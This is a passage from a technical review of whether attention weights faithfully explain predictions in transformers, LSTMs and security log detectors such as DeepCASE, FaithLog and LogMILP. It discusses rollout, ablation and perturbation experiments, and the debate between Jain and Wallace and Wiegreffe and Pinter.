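In a hypothetical transformer with two layers and two positions, position one in the second layer puts 0.9 of its attention on itself and 0.1 on position two. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.95 and 0.05. In the first layer, the averaged weights are (0.6, 0.4) for position one and (0.2, 0.8) for position two. Rollout gives the first event 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.58 and the second event 0.42, compared with raw weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the last layer.

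This calculation assumes that information mixes in proportion to the weights, and that half of it stays in place at every layer. It omits the lengths and directions of the value vectors and everything the model does between one attention layer and the next. As with ordinary weights, rollout scores cannot be negative and always sum to 1. They are also the same whichever label the user asks about. In an example from Mondal and Jagtap, rollout highlights both dogs in a picture, although the label concerns only one. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method but defines "influence" only as what the rollout matrix encodes, not as what happens to the model's internal vectors.

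Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the prediction. The average rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13. Rollout can therefore improve greatly on raw weights in one task and barely at all in another. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of the simplifying assumptions.

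### DeepCASE's decoder

Van Ede and colleagues reply to critics of attention that each weight multiplies only one event's vector. This does remove the mixing problem from the event decoder, but the other problems remain. The analysis below is an inference from the formula and the published code, not a claim by van Ede and colleagues.

After forming the weighted sum s, the decoder computes W · s + b. Multiplying W by a one-hot vector selects one column of W, so

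W · s + b = s_1w_1 + s_2w_2 + … + s_mw_m + b

where s_k is the total attention on event type k, w_k is the matching column and m is the number of types. The columns are value vectors that enter one step later. Training can make them long or short and point them in any direction. The ReLU and the second layer then play the part of f. An event type's contribution to the prediction therefore depends on its column and on these later steps, as well as on its total attention.

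This is more likely to change an explanation when the totals are close. In the beaconing and mining example, beaconing had 0.967 of the attention and the mining-pool logins had 0.019. That ranking is fairly safe, because the logins would need about 51 times the effect of beaconing to contribute as much. The ranking is not safe in the cluster with the recently registered domain (62.64%) and the unusual data upload (32.29%), where an upload with twice the effect would overtake the domain. Van Ede and colleagues did not measure the effects, so the percentages alone don't show which event contributed more. The ReLU also complicates the comparison, because a hidden unit may not respond to an event type until its total passes some threshold.

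An event can also count against the prediction. The invented decoder used earlier to explain the attention query gave beaconing a probability of 1/(1 + exp(4 − 6a)), where a was the total attention on a domain visit and 1 − a the total on a check for software updates. Since 6a − 4 = 2a − 4(1 − a), the domain visit has an effect of 2 and the update check an effect of −4. Multiplied by the original attention totals of 0.2 and 0.8, these give contributions of 0.4 and −3.2. The update check therefore kept the probability of beaconing down to 0.06, but an analyst who saw it at the top of the list with 80% of the attention might take it as the reason to expect beaconing.

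The weights must sum to 1 even when the context contains no useful information. Van Ede and colleagues say that the probability of the observed event then stays low and the series goes to an analyst. That is likely for rare events but not guaranteed for common ones. The constants b and d allow the decoder to predict a common event from its frequency alone, so a type that made up 30% of all events could pass the threshold of 0.2 with no help from the context. DeepCASE would still show ten weights as usual. The weight on the "NO CONTEXT" placeholder, 47.95% in one benign cluster, is also ambiguous. It could be weight that was not useful elsewhere, like the weight on BERT's separator token. But the placeholder has its own column in W, so it could also be real evidence that the machine had been quiet.

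The weights are non-unique in a different way here than in BERT. One-hot vectors of different types are never combinations of each other, so s fixes the total weight for each type, and only the split among repeated events of the same type is free. The attention query constrains the weights less, because it adjusts them to raise a single number, the probability of the event that occurred. If the context contains ten different types, nine of the weights can vary freely, and many sets of weights will usually give the same probability. Which set the query returns depends on where the search began and when it stopped.

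The sum s also discards the order of events. Order can still influence the weights, because DeepCASE's encoder reads the events in sequence, but an analyst cannot recover the order from the totals.

The encoder also brings back a form of mixing, because it computes all ten weights from one summary of the whole context. An event can therefore affect the prediction by changing the weights on other events. For example, a network could put its attention on the domain visit if the context begins with an unusual login, and on the update check if it does not. The login could have a weight near zero and still determine the prediction. Multiplying the weights by one-hot vectors does not prevent this, because the weights already depend on the login.

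### When weights and contributions agree

Replacing an event with a neutral one lowers the score in exact proportion to its weight under these conditions, which follow from the formula at the start:

- each weighted vector contains information about one event only
- the score is a linear function of the weighted sum
- all the events have the same effect, measured against the neutral event
- the replacement leaves the weights unchanged.

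Under the third condition, the weights don't affect the score. If every event has an effect of 2, for example, the score is 2 whatever the weights are. Attention is more useful when the relevant events have similar effects and the irrelevant ones have effects near zero and receive little weight. The weights then affect the score and give roughly the right list of events. Training may well lead to this, because a network predicts better when it puts its weight on informative events. But training rewards only the prediction, and the network can reach the same prediction by shrinking an event's vector instead of lowering its weight.

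Attention weights can rank events correctly even when they don't match the events' exact contributions. If all the effects are positive and the output rises with the score, event A contributes more than event B whenever A's advantage in weight is greater than B's advantage in effect. Rankings based on very uneven weights are therefore more trustworthy than those based on close weights, provided the other conditions hold.

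Recent work on larger models suggests that attention weights contain much information about contributions, but that a plain average of the weights predicts contributions poorly. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) blocked the access of models that reason about images to random sets of image regions. In one model, average attention scored 0.40 at predicting the effects, against 0.31 for random guesses. A formula that gave each head its own learned importance scored 0.72, but only because Kang and colleagues had fitted it to the measured effects of blocking regions in 2,000 training examples.

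DeepCASE has only one set of weights, so there are no heads to combine, but researchers could calibrate it in a similar way. They could replace each type of event with a neutral one and use the change in the prediction to estimate that type's effect, then multiply the effect by the total attention. They could do this without the confidential Lastline data because the code and the HDFS logs are public.

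## Experiments that replace, remove or retrain attention weights

An event's attention weight may or may not match its contribution, depending on what the model has learned, so researchers have to measure the match in trained models. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two expectations in *Attention is not Explanation*. If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently.

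Their main model read each text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions, and then applied one set of attention weights. They trained it on ten English datasets, including film reviews, news articles and question answering. Two tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. One was to detect whether a summary carried the diagnostic code for diabetes, and the other was to tell acute from chronic anaemia. These tasks are closer to alert triage than film reviews are. The summaries average about 2,000 words, and only 17% of the diabetes training examples are positive.

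### Agreement with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on the size of the gradient for each word and the other on leave-one-out scores, which come from removing one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. A τ of 0.42 means that about 71% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

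The table gives the average τ for four of the tasks, with a range where the two labels have different averages. The word-by-word model in the last column has attention but no recurrent network, so each vector contains information about only one word.

| Task | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: leave-one-out | Word-by-word model: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
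| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Anaemia | 0.46–0.47 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 |

The low τ values are mainly due to the recurrent network, probably because it spreads information about each word over its neighbours' vectors. The word-by-word model reached 0.75 or more on the same summaries, so the low values can't be mainly due to the way Kendall's τ is calculated. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, and most pairs in a 2,000-word summary consist of two words that hardly matter. Random ordering among those words could lower τ even if the rankings agreed on the few important ones.

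A low τ does not show which ranking is wrong. Jain and Wallace said that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth, and that nobody can say exactly how strong their correlation with attention should be. They found that gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. According to Chaszczewicz, Neely and colleagues objected in 2021 that such comparisons assume one of the methods is nearly ideal, and found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. A low τ is therefore good evidence that attention weights in a recurrent model are not interchangeable with these measures, but weaker evidence that the weights are unfaithful.

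### Very different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, keeping the vectors fixed, and took the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling hardly changed the prediction even though the largest weight was high. One negative film review scored 0.01, where 0 is fully negative, with most of the attention on the word "waste". Shuffling its weights changed the score by a median of 0.006.

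They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged, which for classification meant a change of at most 0.01 in the output. They measured the difference between the two sets by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no position in common. For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. A high original weight made such alternatives only slightly harder to find.

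Summaries that the model labelled as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions greatly, and the search found few sets of very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes very precisely, so the prediction fails if the model doesn't attend to them. Summaries labelled as not diabetic have no such words, and their weights could change with little effect on the prediction. Security data may show the same asymmetry, because a malicious label may depend on one revealing event. A benign label often depends on there being no such event, but the weights must still sum to 1.

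The search shows that the output did not require the original weights, given the vectors, but not that a trained attention layer would ever produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that these alternatives might be unlikely under the model's own parameters, and that a prediction may have several good explanations. They thought a model should highlight all the explanations in that case, but accepted that others might be content with one sufficient explanation.

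### Removing weights until the label changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors at the input of the attention layer. This is an easier test than identifying important words, because attention is not faulted when the encoder mixes information between words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again. Their models classified Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings in film, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models applied their final attention to whole sentences and others to single words.

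Removing the single position with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. In the exceptions, the two weights tended to be close. But the effect was often small. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label for only about 9% of the Yahoo questions and 14% of the film reviews, although most of these texts had few sentences. One likely reason is that the texts repeat information. A question about sport may mention it in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the model to choose the right topic.

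They therefore removed positions in order until the label changed, and compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. The gradient is how fast the probability of the predicted label changes with each attention weight. It measures roughly how strongly the vector at that position favours the label, so the product is close to the weight times effect discussed earlier. If an order puts the important positions first, the label should change after few removals.

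Attention did better than random order but usually worse than the gradient. In each of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. The product often did slightly better than the gradient. In word-level models with recurrent encoders, even the best orders often changed the label only after removing most of the text. An explanation that needs hundreds of words is of little use to an analyst, even if it is correct.

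The results depended heavily on the encoder. Labels changed much sooner when each vector contained information about only a word and its two nearest neighbours on either side. With no encoder, they changed after few removals, and attention was about as good as the gradient or better. But the word-level models without an encoder were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent one. DeepCASE falls between these cases because its one-hot vectors contain no information about their neighbours, but its weights come from a recurrent network that processes the whole context.

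Serrano and Smith did not find the smallest set of positions whose removal would change each label, because checking every combination would have taken too long. The gradient order often beat attention, which proves that attention is not the best ranking, but the gradient order may not be the best either. The test also records only changes of label, so if removing an event lowered the probability of "malicious" from 0.99 to 0.60, the event would count as having no effect.

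### The reply: are learned weights arbitrary?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the link between them that an explanation should describe. They also thought the search for alternative weights had too much freedom, because it treated each text separately, and an average film review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to keep the same. Finally, they argued that attention provides one explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not refute it.

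Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on LSTM models for the two-label tasks. In the simplest, they trained the models with equal weights at every position and checked whether the F1 score fell. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for long film reviews. On the other three tasks the drop was less than 0.01. They left the two news tasks out of the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

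Comparing learned attention with equal weights is a useful check before interpreting any weights. In a similar comparison, DeepCASE's attention covered more of the later Lastline data than equal weights did, but less of HDFS. A gain over equal weights shows that learned attention helps the model as a whole, but not that the weights on a particular text are faithful. The model could also need attention for a few texts and ignore it for the rest.

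A second test measured how much attention weights vary when nobody tries to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights stayed fairly similar across models on short film reviews but varied widely on summaries for patients without diabetes. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights far from the originals for those summaries. Two models may reach the same label in different ways, and each set of weights may describe its own model, so the variation alone is not evidence of unfaithfulness. But if a security team retrained a classifier, the explanation of an alert could change while the label stayed the same.

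### Borrowed weights and an adversarial model

The most favourable evidence for attention comes from the third test in "Attention is not not Explanation". This test froze the attention weights that an LSTM had learned and gave them to a simpler model that processed each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped the simpler model. The table shows that model's F1 score with four sets of weights.

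| Task | Equal weights | Its own learned weights | Weights from the LSTM | Weights from the adversarial LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with the ones it learned itself, and it even beat an LSTM whose attention weights were all equal. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that they faithfully explain the LSTM's own predictions, because its output layer might rely on information that the recurrent network had spread across all positions, regardless of the attention weights. The weights may also carry some information about the label itself, because the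 LSTM had processed the whole text before computing them.

The last column comes from their fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. Unlike the earlier search, which treated each text separately, this test required a single model that worked for every text. The adversarial models matched the original F1 scores with attention weights that diverged from the originals by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, but larger differences usually made them somewhat less accurate at imitating the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate, though much less so than the earlier search had suggested. On short film reviews, however, the weights could differ almost without limit without making the imitation less accurate.

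For the table, Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversarial models with more extreme weights, and the simpler model usually scored poorly with these weights. Anaemia was again an exception. The adversarial weights for that task had stayed closer to the original ones, and Wiegreffe and Pinter think a few telling words made the original weights hard to replace. They take the poor scores on the other tasks as a sign that ordinary training finds meaningful weights. But on long film reviews, the adversarial LSTM had an F1 score of 0.905, while the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the LSTM's attention weights. Training can therefore produce an accurate model with misleading attention weights, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the weights can be trusted.

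The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace found that a fixed set of vectors would often give the same output under other weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether a whole trained model would arrive at such weights, and whether the usual weights pick out useful words. Ordinary weights can tend to fall on useful words even if the prediction hardly depends on those weights. They can then give an analyst some hint about where to look, but they may not show what the label depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that anyone looking for the one true, faithful account should hesitate to rely on attention.

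### Training models so that their weights matter

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, proposed an explanation for why shuffling the weights had changed so little. With a linear output layer, the model's score is a weighted average of the scores that each position would give if it had all the attention. They plotted these scores for one film review. In an ordinary LSTM, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole review. The network had copied its prediction to almost every position. If all positions give the same score, shuffling the weights doesn't change the average.

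They thought the cause was that training rewards a classifier only for the label, not for preserving information about individual words. They tried several ways to preserve this information. "Tying" adds a penalty when the vector at a position moves far from the vector of the word there. Another method hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict them as well as classify the text. They then compared F1 scores, in percent, before and after shuffling the attention weights.

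| Task | Ordinary model | Drop after shuffling | Model with tying | Drop after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| News articles | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| Long film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by about one point at most in these comparisons and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. It also made the positions less alike. On news articles, a single position gave the correct label an average probability of 0.887 in the ordinary model and 0.615 with tying. Attaching each word's original vector to the network's output was less effective. On long film reviews, the drop after shuffling was 14.0 points, hardly more than in the ordinary model. The network could presumably keep using the mixed information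 without using the added vectors.

Tutek and Šnajder left the diabetes task out of this comparison because every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0. This drop fits Jain and Wallace's finding that a few words determine the positive cases.

Attention weights can explain a prediction faithfully only if the prediction depends on them, but that dependence is not sufficient. A large weight might fall on a position that is evidence against the label. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful distribution as one that puts most of its weight on words a human reader would judge relevant. This mixes plausibility into faithfulness, and their shuffling experiments test neither directly. They call the improvement "by no means foolproof" and warn that one bad explanation could be harmful in a real decision.

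The gains also became less reliable in deeper networks. With tying, replacing the attention weights with equal weights lowered F1 on long film reviews by 56.2 points in a one-layer network, but by only 7.6 points in a three-layer one. These preliminary experiments reused settings from the one-layer models, so better tuning might help. But ordinary models also depended less on their attention weights as layers were added, so results from one-layer LSTMs may not carry over to larger systems.

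Chrysostomou and Aletras tried a different change. They gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score that does not depend on its context, and multiplied it into the weighted sum:

c = α_1s_1h_1 + … + α_ns_nh_n

Here s_j is the score of the word at position j. They called this task-scaling and tested three versions of it with five encoders, including BERT, on five datasets. Accuracy stayed about the same. The table shows results for the simplest version, using dot-product attention, averaged over encoders and datasets.

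| Ranking | Measure | Without word scores | With word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Labels changed by deleting the top word | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Attention weight | Share of words deleted before the label changes | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Weight × gradient | Labels changed by deleting the top word | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Weight × gradient | Share of words deleted before the label changes | 0.41 | 0.21 |

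Most of the gain therefore went to the product of weight and gradient. The raw weights became worse at finding the single most important word and improved only modestly on the other measure. This may be because part of a word's importance now lies in the formula's s_j, which the gradient includes but the attention weight omits. A developer who added word scores but still displayed only the attention weights might make the explanations worse.

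The product improved most on long texts. In the anaemia summaries, changing the label with it required deleting an average of 220 words without word scores and 44 with them. Across all datasets, BERT also improved but remained the weakest encoder, requiring deletion of 29% of the words, compared with an average of about 17% for the LSTM, GRU and other encoders. Even with these improvements, a person would have a long list of words to read.

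Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared their best ranking with word deletion, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Their ranking needed fewer deletions to change the model's label in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they tested it on models with word scores and the other methods on models without them. If word scores make a model's labels easier to change, any reasonable ranking will need fewer deletions. The other methods did improve in most cases when applied to models with word scores, so some of the 40 wins are probably due to the model rather than to attention.

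Another option is to make attention sparse, so that most weights are zero or close to it. Pandey and Vashisht studied tasks in which the right answer depends on only a small part of the input (*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, 2022). They found that ordinary training can produce accurate models whose attention misses that part, and that training methods that encourage sparsity helped. Sparse attention suits a case with one decisive event better than it suits the phishing chain, where all four events matter together.

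### Averaging heads, or learning which ones matter

Language models have many attention heads in many layers, and the simplest way to get one weight per word is to average them. This average can be almost the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word, and compared cases where a model obeyed with cases where it used the word anyway. For prompts that pulled strongly towards the word, the average attention on its mention in the instruction was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and the attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. A few heads may still have behaved differently, since averaging would hide the difference.

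A better approach is to learn how much each head should count. Kang and colleagues' formula, described earlier, does this for models that reason about images. They fitted it to the measured effects of ablations, so its scores estimate what the model used.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small network to combine the attention weights. The method, ExpNet, uses the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. For each word, it takes each head's attention from BERT's classification token to the word and from the word back to the token, and the network turns these 24 numbers into a score for the word's importance. The network learns from texts in which people, or in some cases the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have marked the words that justify the label. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third. The F1 scores below measure agreement with human markings on the third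 task.

| Method | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Raw attention scored lower than ExpNet but higher than integrated gradients and rollout on all three tasks. It also came close to the method that combines attention with gradients. On ungrammatical sentences, random choice scored higher than every method except ExpNet, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure. People had marked an average of 15 word pieces per sentence in that task, and a method can score well by marking many words.

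ExpNet had an advantage on this measure because it could vary how many words it marked in each text, whereas the competing methods had to mark a fixed number. On a measure that uses only the ranking of the words, ExpNet led on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods were slightly ahead on the other two tasks. ExpNet's higher F1 scores may therefore come partly from how many words it marked as well as which ones.

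More importantly, ExpNet was trained to match human judgements, and nothing in its training required it to reflect how BERT reached the label. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a component that learns from human justifications applies here. BERT may attend to an offensive word in a recognisable way even when its decision depends on something else, and ExpNet would then highlight the offensive word. Mihaila defends agreement with people as the more principled measure, because deleting words produces unnatural text and models can compensate for the missing words. Those are real problems with ablation, but they don't show that an explanation people find plausible is faithful to the model. For alert triage, training on ablations would be better for auditing the model, and training on analysts' markings would be better for showing analysts the events they would want to see.

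### Fairer faithfulness tests for language models

Researchers have also improved the tests by using soft perturbation, which avoids choosing a fixed number of words to delete. Each word has a score between 0 and 1, and the test keeps the word's vector with that probability or else sets it to zero. If the scores are faithful, keeping the high-scoring words should preserve the output and removing them should change it. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that the test favours some scoring methods for the wrong reason.

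Suppose a test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. One method gives three words the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the test keeps an average of 1.5 words with the first and 0.89 with the second, so the first will usually look better when the goal is to preserve the output. Raw attention weights would do especially badly without rescaling. They sum to 1, so the test would keep one word on average, however long the text.

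Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. In the example, squaring the first set of scores makes the two methods identical. They repeat the test for different shares because a method may be good at finding a few sufficient words but poor at finding everything relevant.

They used the corrected tests on Llama and Mistral language models to compare methods, including raw attention from the last layer. They also introduced Grad-ELLM, another version of weight times effect, which multiplies attention by the value vector and by the gradient of the output. Grad-ELLM did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. Adding gradients to attention therefore helps with one aspect of faithfulness, but these results don't show that any one method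 has replaced the others.

The result also depends on whether the model recalculates its attention weights after each word is removed. Huang and Chan run the test both ways. Keeping the original weights mainly measures what each word's vector contributed, while recalculating them also counts how the model redirects its attention to the remaining words. In a test of DeepCASE, fixing the weights would isolate the event decoder. Recalculating them would also reveal events like the unusual login imagined earlier, which has almost no weight itself but determines where the rest of the weight goes.

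## Tests against known causes in logs, alerts and medical records

When researchers know which event caused a failure or an attack, they can check whether the attention weights highlight it. If the weights highlight another event, the detector may have relied on the wrong event, and the weights may correctly show this. Or the detector may have relied on the right event even though most of the weight was on another. Ablating the highlighted event helps tell these cases apart.

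### Four log detectors and the root cause

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk*, ran both tests on four detectors that look for anomalies in system logs: LogRobust, PLELog, NeuralLog and SwissLog. They had first surveyed engineers at a large cloud provider about what would make them trust such a detector.

They ranked the events in each anomalous sequence by attention weight and counted how often a root-cause event came first or in the top five. They then removed the event with the highest weight, ran the detector again and recorded how often that event had supported the detection, which they call the support rate. The table also includes FaithLog, a detector they built to do better on both tests. Thunderbird and BGL are public logs from supercomputers, and System A is an industrial system.

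| Logs | Detector | Root cause ranked first | Root cause in top five | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | Average of the four | 13.7% | 41.1% | 61.3% |
| Thunderbird | Best of the four | 17.4% | 53.5% | 71.4% |
| Thunderbird | FaithLog | 34.1% | 55.9% | 82.7% |
| BGL | Average of the four | 37.8% | 58.2% | 70.2% |
| BGL | Best of the four | 44.3% | 73.5% | 81.8% |
| BGL | FaithLog | 70.0% | 79.4% | 88.6% |
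| System A | Average of the four | 48.1% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| System A | Best of the four | 52.5% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| System A | FaithLog | 58.4% | 81.6% | 83.3% |

An engineer who checked only the top event would usually have missed the root cause on Thunderbird, but would have found one about half the time on System A. A detector can be right about an anomaly and still give most weight to one of its side effects, so He et al. go too far when they conclude from the Thunderbird results that the detections themselves are untrustworthy.

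The hit rates are also hard to interpret because the paper reports neither the length of the sequences nor the number of root causes in each, so readers can't compare the rates with chance. If a sequence had 100 events and one root cause, a random choice would be right 1% of the time and five random choices would include the root cause 5% of the time, so the Thunderbird averages would be impressive. If it had 20 events and three root causes, one random choice would be right 15% of the time and five would include at least one root cause 60% of the time, so attention would be worse than chance.

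He and colleagues also don't explain how they identified the root causes. *Seeing the Needle in the Haystack* (Wong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used BGL and took its answers from tags on individual log entries. If He and colleagues did the same, a "root cause" is an entry tagged as anomalous, which might record a symptom of the failure instead of its cause.

A different problem with the support rate is that its definition is probably worded backwards. He and colleagues write that the event supported the detection if confidence rises after the event is removed, and suppressed it if confidence falls. But removing evidence for an anomaly should make the detector less confident, and their training method for FaithLog rewards a fall. If the written definition were correct, FaithLog's high support rates would mean that this part of its training had backfired. Wong and colleagues, who cite them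 for a very similar measure, also count a fall as a success.

Even on that reading, a support rate of 61.3% doesn't mean that the detectors relied on the top event that often. Any fall in confidence seems to count, however small, and removing a random event might lower the confidence about as often. The result for NeuralLog on Thunderbird is more informative. Its weights put a root cause in the top five events more often than those of the other three detectors, but its top event was the least likely to have supported the detection, with a support rate of 40.4%.

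He and colleagues report the two scores separately, so the support rate is unclear for cases where the top event was not a root cause. A high rate in those cases would suggest that the detectors relied on the wrong events, while a low rate would suggest that the weights did not correctly show which events the detectors relied on.

### How FaithLog learns where to attend

FaithLog makes two attention calculations and subtracts one from the other, so an event can have a negative score. Its training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

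- Cross-entropy penalises wrong labels for whole sequences.
- A ranking loss trains a separate "locator" that gives each event a root-cause score. The loss is max(0, 1 + n − a), where n is the highest score in a normal sequence and a is the highest score in an anomalous one. It reaches zero once a exceeds n by at least 1.
- An alignment loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls the attention scores towards the locator's scores.
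- A consistency loss, 1 + p′ − p, compares the detector's confidence p in the full sequence with its confidence p′ after the event with the most attention has gone. The loss shrinks as the gap between them grows.

None of these losses uses a root-cause label. The locator learns only from the difference between normal and anomalous sequences, so it will tend to give high scores to events that are rare in normal sequences. A symptom that appears only during failures could score as highly as the cause.

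The higher hit rates are better evidence for FaithLog than the higher support rates, because the consistency loss trains it on nearly the same quantity that the support rate measures. On Thunderbird, FaithLog ranked a root cause first about twice as often as the best of the other detectors, but its lead in ranking one among the top five was only 2.4 percentage points. He and colleagues did not switch off the losses one at a time, so the source of the gains is unknown. They also don't report how accurately FaithLog detects anomalies, so a team deciding whether to use it can't tell whether it gives better explanations but misses more anomalies.

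### Training attention by removing entries

Engineers often know that something went wrong during a certain period but not which log entry recorded it. Wong and colleagues designed a detector called LogMILP for this situation. It learns only from labels for whole windows of log entries. During training, it finds the entry with the most attention in each anomalous window, replaces that entry's vector with zeros and makes a second prediction. The penalty is

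max(0, Δ − (P − P′))

where P and P′ are the probabilities of an anomaly before and after the replacement, and Δ is the fall that the training demands.

The table compares LogMILP with a version trained without this penalty. "Tagged entries found" is the number of tagged anomalous entries among the three with the highest weights, divided by the most that any three entries could include. "Output depends on top entry" is the share of anomalous windows in which blanking the entry with the highest weight lowers the probability by more than a set amount.

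| Logs | Tagged entries found: without penalty | With penalty | Output depends on top entry: without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.249 | 0.349 | 0.046 | 0.973 |
| Spirit | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.010 | 0.966 |
| ZooKeeper | 0.872 | 0.892 | 0.013 | 0.996 |

Without the penalty, the ZooKeeper detector's weights fell mostly on tagged entries, but blanking the top entry almost never changed the result. Perhaps most of these windows contain several anomalous entries, any one of which is enough to trigger the detector. An engineer following the weights would have found the problem, but would have been wrong to think that the alarm depended on the top entry. Attention weights that do well on a test against known causes can therefore still fail a test of faithfulness.

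BGL shows the opposite failure. With the penalty, the output nearly always depended on the top entry, but the top three included only about a third of the tagged entries they could have included. The detector seems to have relied largely on untagged entries, which might be early signs of trouble or coincidences in the data. Either way, the weights pointed to something that affected the output, and the mismatch with the tags came mainly from the detector.

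The near-perfect scores in the last column need some caution because the training rewards almost exactly what the test measures. Training also penalizes the network for staying confident when an entry is blanked, so it may have learned to lower the probability whenever any entry is blank. Blanking a random entry would show whether this had happened, but Wong and colleagues do not report such a test. With the penalty, the detector's F1 rose on all three datasets, for example from 0.899 to 0.934 on BGL.

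### Displays without a test

Some security papers show the attention weights for a few sequences and explain why those weights make sense. *DeepEAD* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adapts DeepCASE's design to login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. For each event, it reads the ten events before and the ten after on the same device. It divides the attention among four attributes of each of these 20 events, such as login type and whether the login succeeded, which gives 80 weights.

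On average, the nearest events had the highest weights, which Wang and colleagues say agrees with their assumption that nearby events are the most relevant. In the one anomaly they display, however, the highest weights were on events four to six places away. They suggest that this was because a pattern of logins and logoffs had repeated itself. That may be right, but the display cannot be evidence against their interpretation if they count high weights on near events as support and find another explanation for high weights on distant ones. The data included labels for events from a staged attack, but Wang and colleagues used these to measure detection, not to check the weights.

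A display of DeepEAD's attention weights also leaves out everything the network learns in its second stage of training. In the first stage, the network learns to predict the event under judgement from its context. Wang and colleagues then freeze the parts that compute the attention weights and train new output layers to label events as normal or anomalous. A given context therefore has the same 80 weights before and after the second stage, although the network now makes a different decision. The new layers improved detection from 0.939 to 0.958, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

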